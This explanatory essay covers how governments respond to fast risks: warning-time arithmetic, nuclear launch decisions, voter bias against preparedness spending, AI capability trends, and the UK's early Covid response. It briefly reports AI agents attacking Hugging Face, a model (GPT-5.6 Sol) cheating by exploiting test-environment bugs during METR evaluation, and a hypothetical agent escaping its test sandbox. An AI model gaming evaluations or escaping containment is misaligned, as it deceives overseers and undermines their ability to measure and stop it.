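# How democracies respond to fast-moving risks, from nuclear escalation to AI

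## What makes a risk fast, and what a response requires

Elected governments usually act slowly, and mostly on purpose. A ministry consults, a cabinet agrees on a position, a legislature amends the bill, and opponents challenge the law in court. This process gives people a say in decisions that affect them and officials a chance to catch their mistakes. Most public business, from pensions to road building, can wait for it.

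Some dangers develop too quickly for lengthy deliberation. A nuclear missile flies between continents in about half an hour, and an infectious disease can grow from a local outbreak to an epidemic in weeks. Since the early Cold War, the United States has responded to the nuclear danger by giving the president sole authority, the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a related difficulty because an incident may be over within days, and AI systems change while legislatures are still drafting rules for them.

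A risk is fast-moving if it can cause irreversible harm before a government's ordinary procedures produce a decision. Whether a risk counts as fast depends on who has to respond. Three days' notice of a flood gives a fire brigade enough time to act, but not a parliament.

### The response-time inequality

Warning time, written W below, is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point at which action can no longer prevent the harm. Response time is the time a government needs to detect the sign, interpret it, decide and carry out the decision. A response succeeds only if

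$$t_{detect} + t_{interpret} + t_{decide} + t_{implement} < W.$$

Detection lasts from the moment a sign exists until someone responsible for looking for it notices it. A satellite can pick up a rocket launch almost at once, whereas a new virus may circulate for weeks before any laboratory tests for it. During interpretation, people work out whether the sign is real and what it means. The decision stage ends when someone with legal authority chooses a course of action. Implementation covers everything between the order and its effect, and is easy to underestimate. For example, a quarantine order does not lower the number of new patients until the people already infected have fallen ill.

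A minute saved is worth the same at any stage, so the longest stage usually offers the most room for improvement. But a government that cuts interpretation short will act on more mistakes. It can also let stages overlap, such as by putting crews on standby while analysts are still arguing, and then the sum of the stages overstates the response time. Governments can extend the time available too, with sensors that pick up earlier signs or defences that hold out longer.

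Governments can do much of the work of responding before any sign appears. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 civil servants and others who work on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Several described that governance as reactive, improving only after a disaster. A United Nations official who worked on health security told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". A government that starts with no stockpile, staff or legal power has an implementation time longer than W, however quickly its leaders decide. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how some insiders see the problem than of how common that view is.

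### Four clocks

Intercontinental missiles reach their targets in around 30 minutes, according to *Munich Security Conference*, an account by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH of a virtual-reality exercise that puts participants in the US president's place. A country that wants to fire its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them has to fit all four stages into that half hour. Firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands is called launch on warning. It does not stop the incoming warheads. The 30-minute deadline is for using the land-based missiles, and it matters less to a country that keeps enough weapons on submarines at sea.

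**An epidemic.** Here there is a growth rate and no fixed deadline. To get a warning time out of a growth rate, one has to choose a level that counts as too late. If cases double every *d* days, the time from the present number $x_0$ to a critical number $X$ is

$$W = d \times \log_2 (X / x_0).$$

With 100 cases, a doubling time of three days and hospitals that can treat 10,000 patients, W is about 20 days. A government that takes three weeks over the first three stages has missed it, and every three days of delay doubles the number of patients.

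**An AI incident.** The range is hours to weeks. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company established on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, so interpretation alone took longer than the attack. In the worst case, a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot readily stop it. W then ends when the operators lose the means to intervene, which may be well before anyone outside sees damage.

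**AI capability.** The last clock is the speed at which frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, improves. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a competent newcomer two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run unattended.

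*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates are near four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tasks, requires 80% reliability instead of 50%, and limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months; two later models beat both trends. AISI also fitted METR's data at 80% reliability and got 4.2 months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*, but cites the number as evidence from outside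 the company. The agreement among these recent estimates is weaker than it looks, because AISI's cyber tasks are a separate measurement but its 4.2 months comes from METR's data and Anthropic did not measure its figure itself.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, few of which were long. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, double the previous number. Once a model solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR (2026)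 estimated in March that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR (2026) also caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any public model it had run on the same setup, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

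The formula for W helps show which of these errors matter. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon that is 30% too high brings the estimated date of any given threshold forward by about two months. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 give dates nearly fifteen months apart. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole forecast.

The newest evidence on the pace of AI progress conflicts. METR published its November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues. But METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth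 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report of a 3.6-month doubling time and of tasks as long as a working week. A separate METR study of Anthropic estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Against this, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks with automatic scoring favor tidy problems, and that performance on real work is far lower and growing more slowly. OpenAI's internal data support the claim that performance is lower. *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which is far shorter than a working week. Whether growth is also slower is harder to settle.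 By October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, this means that the length of task agents could complete at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases his case for slower growth on results between June and October under a stricter standard of 80% success.

If task length keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years a statute might take, and roughly 4,000-fold over a four-year electoral term. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the increases would be about 11-fold and 116-fold. These figures illustrate scale, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Even at the slower pace, task length would double at least five times in the more than three years that the European Union's AI Act took to go from proposal to entry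 into force. This growth mainly limits how long a rule written around today's models will fit the models in use; longer tasks are not in themselves a harm.

### False alarms, missed warnings and when to act

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not exist, while a missed warning is a sign of real danger that nobody acts on in time. Given the same evidence, a government that acts on weaker signs will miss fewer dangers and respond to more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it leaves less time to respond.

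The simplest rule for choosing is to act when

$$p \times H > C,$$

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that action would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of acting.

Suppose a monitoring team sees signs that an AI agent has escaped its test environment, and puts the probability at 5%. Cutting the agent's network access for two days costs $2 million in lost work. If the escape is real, the cut prevents $500 million of damage. The expected benefit is $25 million, so the team should cut access, as it should at any probability above 0.4%. On average, nineteen in twenty such alarms will be false, but twenty cuts cost $40 million and prevent one loss of $500 million.

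The team could also wait a day for better evidence. If the delay would settle the question for certain, and a real escape would do $\Delta H$ of otherwise preventable damage in the meantime, acting at once is better when

$$p \times \Delta H > (1 - p) \times C.$$

The left side is the expected damage from waiting when the danger is real, and the right side is the expected cost of acting when it is not. If the first day's damage would be $200 million, the left side is $10 million and the right side is $1.9 million. Acting early is clearly better, because waiting can save at most the small cost of the precaution, and the team can restore access as soon as the alarm proves false.

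The numbers are very different for a president who receives a warning of a missile attack. Assume, for illustration, that launching on a false alarm starts a war that kills 50 million people, and that launching at once on a real attack saves 5 million more lives than retaliating later. The first rule would never permit a launch, because it counts the 50 million deaths even when the attack is certain, and launching would save only 5 million lives. That is too strict, since in a real attack the war has already begun. The second inequality counts those deaths only if the alarm is false, and it still requires the probability of a real attack to exceed about 91%.

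A warning of nuclear attack rarely justifies enough confidence to launch, because real attacks are so rare. If sensors never missed an attack, but attacks came on one day in a million and convincing false alarms on one day in a hundred thousand, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Early-warning systems have produced convincing false alarms more than once. Waiting is risky, but a launch cannot be undone, and waiting allows time for evidence to show whether the attack is real. Defenders of launch on warning reply that visible readiness to fire deters attacks, a benefit left out of any calculation that starts after the alarm.

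### Who contributes what

Permanent officials do most of the detecting, interpreting and implementing. They run the laboratories and sensor networks, keep the plans, and stay in post when governments change. They can usually take small, reversible precautions under powers they already hold, which suits cases like the network cut. But they lack a mandate to impose large burdens on the public.

Legislatures are poorly placed to act within a short warning time, so they contribute mainly beforehand, by funding preparation and deciding who may do what, and under which conditions. A statute that already gives an agency the power to act can cut the decision stage from years to hours. After the event, legislators can investigate and change the law.

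Courts rule on whether a government measure is lawful, and a judge can suspend one within days. For the fastest dangers, such as a missile attack, that is too late to change the outcome. Earlier rulings still matter during a crisis, because officials who know the limits of their powers spend less time consulting lawyers.

Elected politicians make the choices that experts cannot settle, such as how much economic damage to accept for a given reduction in risk, and voters can remove them for choosing badly. Between crises, they also decide how much to spend on the other stages. The action rule counts costs and benefits to the whole country, but incumbents also have elections to win, and a precaution that averts a disaster leaves voters little to see.

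## Why elections reward relief more than prevention

Suppose a river has a 5% chance of a serious flood in any year. If a mayor builds a flood wall, there is about a 19% chance that a serious flood will come during her four-year term. If none comes, she faces voters with a bill for the wall and no proof that the town needed it. Even if a flood comes and the wall holds, voters see only a high river and have to imagine the damage the wall prevented. If she builds no wall and the town floods, voters can watch her hand out aid on the news.

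Voters can reward an incumbent only for what they notice and can trace to somebody in office. Relief spending, the public money that goes to victims after a disaster, meets both conditions because people know when a cheque arrived and who was in power at the time. Preparedness spending is made before a disaster to prevent it or reduce its damage, so its benefit is a loss that does not happen, often years later when somebody else is in office. An incumbent with a limited budget who is seeking re-election therefore has a reason to favour relief, even where prevention would do more good.

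### Votes and disaster spending in American counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their data cover the counties of every state except Alaska, which does not report results by county. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control works and planning for earthquakes. They then added up each county's spending over the three years before each election, took damage to property and crops from a separate database, and estimated

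$$V_{ct} = \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}.$$

Here *V* is the vote share of the president's party in county *c* at election *t*, and *D*, *R* and *P* are damage, relief and preparedness, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The term $\gamma_c$ removes anything constant about a county, $\eta_t$ removes the national swing, and *u* is the error. The estimates therefore show whether a county's vote shifted towards the president's party when its spending rose more than spending elsewhere.

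Relief spending was associated with a higher vote share for the incumbent president's party. In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief is 0.454 (standard error 0.133). Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person is associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness spending is −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

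Prevention could still help the president's party indirectly, by reducing damage that voters would otherwise blame on the party. The estimated effects of damage on the party's vote are negative, which is consistent with this, but they are too imprecise to show that voters punished the party for damage.

Presidents did not distribute relief at random, which weakens the case that relief itself won votes. Each additional percentage point of support for the president's party at the previous election was associated with 1.8% more relief, but preparedness money did not follow this pattern. Part of the difference between relief and preparedness in their link to votes could therefore reflect where presidents sent relief rather than how voters reacted to it. Controlling for earlier votes and fixed county traits reduces this problem, and the result held in several other specifications, but none of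 these checks is equivalent to an experiment.

Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters might respond this way. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit cannot fully explain the pattern. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which is evidence against short memory as the explanation. The form of relief mattered more, since relief that went directly to individuals won votes but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward spending such as a grant to raise a family's house above flood level. The study also had no measure of media coverage, so it could not show how much of the difference such coverage explains.

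Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can outlast the news coverage. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) cites *How lasting is voter gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011), a study of the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany, among the evidence that timely relief can bring incumbents large and durable gains. If so, voters can remember a benefit for years, and prevention is at a disadvantage because they don't notice its benefits.

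But relief does not always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the mishandled early response outweighed the money that came later. Voters also judge how a government handles the emergency.

### What a dollar of preparedness is worth

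A bias towards relief matters only if prevention works. To test whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the current cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle.

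Flood walls and levees last longer than that. At an interest rate of 4% a year, and with the works losing 6% of their value annually, each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives

$$\frac{7.37}{1.17 \times 1.26 - 1} \approx 15,$$

where 1.17 and 1.26 are the four-year equivalents of the two rates. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that $1 of preparedness averts $15 of damage.

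The $15 figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the first estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The result is also somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the coefficient as a simple percentage relationship. This ignores the one dollar per person added before taking logarithms, which matters a good deal when spending is only a dollar or two per person. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that a government that has already built its most urgent defences will get less from the next ones. In another respect the estimate is too low, because it counts only property and crops and puts no value on lives.

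Even at the low end of the estimates, preparedness saves more than it costs. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. These figures suggest that preparedness spending was too low, but not that relief was too generous, since victims need help whatever the government did beforehand.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

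Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in their title. Gailmard and Patty offer a kinder explanation in *Preventing Prevention*. The voters in their model are rational but cannot tell useful preventive spending from waste, and that alone can lead them to discourage prevention. A simplified example shows how.

Suppose that 70 of 100 mayors are diligent and 30 are wasteful. The diligent mayors build flood defences only when their engineers privately report a serious risk, which happens in one term out of five. The wasteful mayors give their friends contracts every term for "flood defences" that would not stop a flood. Voters see the spending but not the engineers' reports or the quality of the work.

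In any one term, 14 diligent mayors and all 30 wasteful ones spend money on defences. The chance that a mayor who spends is diligent is therefore

$$\frac{14}{14 + 30} \approx 0.32.$$

A challenger from the same pool is diligent with probability 0.70. Given what they can see, voters who want a diligent mayor should replace any mayor who spends on defences and keep any who does not.

Suppose a diligent mayor's engineers report a serious risk, but she will lose office if she builds defences. If she values her job enough, she won't build them. Where $100 million of work would have averted $1.5 billion of damage, that leaves the town $1.4 billion worse off. Other diligent mayors reason the same way, so soon only wasteful mayors spend on defences, and voters are right to suspect any mayor who does.

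Relief is easier for voters to reward than prevention because they can see the damage it addresses. A mayor who pays flood victims, for example, does not have to persuade anyone that there was a flood.

An audit could break the cycle. Suppose auditors clear every useful project and expose 90% of the wasteful ones before the election. If diligent mayors build when they should, 14 of them and 3 wasteful mayors will pass. A mayor with a clean audit then has an 82% chance of being diligent, so voters should keep her. If the audit exposes less than 80% of wasteful projects, voters still do better to elect a challenger. Voters also have to trust the auditors, which is one argument for using auditors who do not answer to the incumbent.

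The county data fit this example only loosely, because voters in the example punish prevention, whereas in Healy and Malhotra's estimates they mostly ignore it. One would expect voters to be indifferent to spending they never noticed. Some voters may also be suspicious and others grateful, and a county-level average would hide both reactions.

### What voters say when asked

However, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that surveyed voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators respond to what they believe voters want, but remain more willing to spend on relief. On this account, prevention is underfunded partly because politicians misread their constituents.

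Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave about $48 million to preparedness. That split was far more even than actual federal spending, which favoured relief by about thirty to one between 1985 and 2010.

Bechtel and Mannino found no relationship between living through a disaster and wanting more protection, whether they measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by recorded damage and injuries in their counties. People who described themselves as patient favoured preparedness somewhat more. The results suggest that a disaster may not teach the public to prepare for the next one, but the survey was taken at one point in time, so it could not compare the same people's views before and after a disaster.

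Information had a clearer effect. The researchers told a random third of respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the group without this information, which gave about $44 million on average. In a second experiment, cutting the price of a proposed flood dam from $14 million to $2 million raised support by nearly five points on a scale from 10 to 100. Both effects appeared among Democrats and Republicans. The effects were modest, but they suggest that people resist prevention partly because they don't know what it achieves.

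These surveys of opinion and the county data on votes can both be accurate. A survey presents the choice and its price. In an election, voters have to know what the incumbent spent on levees and weigh it against taxes, wars and everything else with a single vote. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey.

Ballot measures come closer to the survey's question. In 2006, the year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many in areas that would gain little directly. Public concern about flooding can fade quickly, however. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection first, though the two questions are not quite comparable.

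A government can also make prevention visible while it is under way. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra report that the change from 1996 to 2000 in the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

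### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI is a harder test, because the worst harms people fear from it have not happened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate to act on AI. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

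Other accounts of the exit polls describe a narrower question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority called "AI data centers", the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, crucial or a major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. American networks often share exit-poll interviews, so the CBS figure may not be an independent measurement.

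Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, but few chose AI when pollsters asked for a single issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, says AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll chose the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026).

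Yet Cygnal's respondents also placed AI companies and data centres among the industries Democrats should crack down on. On the day of the midterms, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. As with flood control in California, many people supported a restriction when they could vote on it directly, whether or not the issue affected which candidate they chose.

It is hard to tell how many votes data centres changed. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Democrats who took a hard line on data centres and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to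 do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to gain by opposing them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such ads. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to President Trump, so a good result for Democrats is weak evidence that any one policy won votes.

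Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale deployment, but distrust of an industry can equally be about jobs or privacy. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports wider unease in an October poll, but it does not show how many people feared a loss of control either.

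The exit polls therefore give candidates a reason to oppose a data centre, but little reason to expect votes for funding a team that can contain an escaped AI agent. Residents can see the data centre, hear its fans and read their electricity bills, but they will probably never hear of the team if it does its job. This fits the pattern in disaster spending, but an exit-poll question about data centres cannot test whether the pattern extends to AI. That would require comparing the election results of incumbents who had funded AI preparedness with those of incumbents who had not.

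Some legislators are preparing anyway. In November a cross-party group in the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker, caucus members plan to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened and advise Congress on a response.

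## How warnings travel through government

A warning often starts with a specialist who has no power to act on it. For example, a virologist reads about unexplained pneumonia and tells a colleague, who tells a government adviser, who briefs officials, who decide whether to tell a minister. If a warning has to go through five people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the minister only about a third of the time. But the same people also hold back false alarms, and a minister who heard every concern would soon stop listening.

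The UK's response to Covid-19 shows this chain in unusual detail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on the country's preparedness in July 2024 and on its political decisions in November 2025. The second report alone drew on oral evidence from 166 witnesses, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

### From first alarm to lockdown

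Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that events in the Chinese city of Wuhan had worried him since about 8 January 2020. On 21 January he emailed Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Official bodies also met promptly. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of experts that advises ministers in a crisis, held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Minutes of the COBR Novel Coronavirus (M)(1) meeting* show that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired a meeting of COBR, the government's crisis committee, on 24 January. The UK had confirmed its first cases by the end of the month.

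Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the school holidays in the middle of the month, according to the second report's executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints in full. The Welsh Cabinet did not discuss the virus before 25 February, and ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland were still discussing it under "any other business" on 24 and 25 February. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, first chaired COBR on 2 March. By then, all four governments knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in the reasonable worst case.

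On 3 March the government published a plan to contain the virus and, if that failed, to delay its spread. The official count was 39 cases, far below the true number because the UK could test so few people. On 13 March, SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, with possibly thousands of new ones a day. Modelling indicated that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with self-isolation and social distancing. From that day the government advised anyone with symptoms to stay at home for a week.

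The government advised household quarantine and social distancing on 16 March, and closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March. By 23 March cases were doubling every three to four days, and London's intensive care units were on course to fill within ten days. Johnson announced a lockdown that evening, 75 days after Woolhouse began to worry and ten days after SAGE revised its estimate.

### Signals and noise

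Hindsight makes Woolhouse's warning look more obviously right than it did at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter warned about this effect in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why Japan's attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and in September they intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. The message looked decisive after the attack, but when it was intercepted it was one of many. Tokyo was asking about other ports too, and there were good reasons to expect Japan to strike in Southeast Asia or against the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter used "signals" for the signs that pointed to the real danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory ones. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected the aircraft and reported them, but the officer who took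 their call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

Earlier outbreaks that had stayed small were part of the noise around Covid-19. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Farrar recalls that SARS, a related coronavirus, killed 774 people and was over in six months. Bird flu in Vietnam the following year killed roughly 60% of the people who caught it but never exceeded about 100 cases. The Inquiry found that Johnson was slow to respond partly because such experiences had made him sceptical and partly because he was optimistic that this virus would also come to nothing.

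It is hard to know how much weight one such email deserved, because nobody has counted the equally worried emails that scientists sent about outbreaks that fizzled out. That uncertainty justifies holding off only on measures that require near certainty. In January it was a good reason not to close the schools, but a poor reason not to buy laboratory equipment, which was cheap enough to be worth buying even if it would probably not be needed.

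### Plans made for another danger

Even a minister who believes a warning has to work with what departments already know how to do. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that much of what looks like a government's choice results from organisations following standard procedures. The Soviet crews who secretly installed missiles in Cuba laid out the sites in the pattern they used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. Such procedures let thousands of people act together at short notice, but they work badly when the danger differs from the one the planners had in mind.

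British planners had prepared for influenza. According to the BBC, the first report argued that the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic, a mild one in which a new virus would inevitably spread. The plan of 3 March carried over the assumption that the government could slow the virus but not stop it. If spread is inevitable, there is little reason to build mass testing and contact tracing, or to work out in advance how a lockdown would begin and end, and none of the four governments had done either.

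Planners also failed to foresee how the virus would spread. People with SARS were most infectious while they were ill, so isolating patients with symptoms had ended that epidemic. Covid-19 also spread from people who felt well. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the failure to foresee this made the UK's influenza preparations ineffective. The advice of 13 March also failed to account for this, since it asked people to stay at home only if they had symptoms.

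### Whose problem it was

Allison also describes a delay in finding the Cuban missiles. American officials decided in early October 1962 to photograph the western end of the island, but the flight did not take place until ten days later. He attributes the delay largely to a dispute between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly the mission.

The UK had the opposite problem, because others were content to leave the virus to one department. The political system treated it mainly as a health matter, so the Department of Health and Social Care both led the early response and told everyone else how it was going. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises the department's "misleading assurances" and finds that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government. Matt Hancock, then health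 secretary, assured Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis effectively. The Inquiry found these assurances unjustified, as quoted in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represents bereaved families.

Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers on the epidemic while sitting on the health department's management team. He told the Inquiry that he seemed at times to be wearing "two hats". Hallett doubts that anyone in that position could keep the department's interests out of advice to the rest of the government, and recommends making the post independent.

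Science advice also stopped reaching ministers by its usual route at a critical time. SAGE normally reported to COBR, but in mid-March the government set up new ministerial committees, and Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, found it "less clear" how advice was reaching them. This uncertainty lasted until May. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that the Inquiry recommends a central taskforce in each of the four nations for future emergencies that involve the whole of government. A taskforce would at least give someone outside the health department the job of checking the department's claims.

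### What changes on the way up

Advice can lose its urgency with each retelling, even if everyone is honest. SAGE gives ministers a single consensus view so that they don't have to settle disputes between scientists, but a consensus can also hide the possibility that should worry them most. If three equally credible groups of modellers estimate that cases double every three, five and seven days, their forecasts imply that cases will multiply by about 25, 7 and 4 over two weeks. A minister who hears only "about five days" will prepare for a sevenfold increase, although the average of the three forecasts is twelvefold and a 25-fold increase would overwhelm the hospitals.

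In early March 2020 the advice was also wrong in places. SAGE recommended holding back restrictions until nearer the peak of the epidemic. One reason was to keep the period of social and economic harm short. Another was the fear that the public would tire of the rules. Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, both expressed this fear. The Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

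Containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientists did not advise abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, adds that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give it up and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. In *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, written for the British Medical Association (BMA), Ireland (2025) quotes BMA council chair Tom Dolphin as saying that medical staff could see a "tidal wave" of patients coming while Johnson was still talking about shaking hands with patients. The BMA took part in the Inquiry and had its members' working conditions to defend.

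People in Downing Street were slow to find out how unprepared the country was for Covid. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a notepad on which one man wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" and another replaced the last two words with an expletive. That weekend, Johnson and a handful of aides began working out a new strategy. Hallett, who chaired the Covid inquiry, found a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government, which largely bypassed the Cabinet. According to Wootton-Cane's *Covid inquiry latest*, she wrote that Johnson had reinforced a culture in which "the loudest voices prevailed" and other colleagues, particularly women, were often ignored.

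It is less clear that this culture delayed the lockdown. Until 13 March the scientists were advising ministers to wait, so a better culture in Downing Street would not have produced a different recommendation. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved throughout, while a small group around the first minister ran the response in Scotland, yet both countries locked down at the same time as England. The comparison is imperfect because both governments relied on London, but it suggests that the shared influenza plan and the shortage of tests did more to delay the first lockdown than the personalities.

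### The arithmetic of delay

If cases double every *d* days, a delay of $\Delta$ days multiplies them by

$$2^{\Delta/d}.$$

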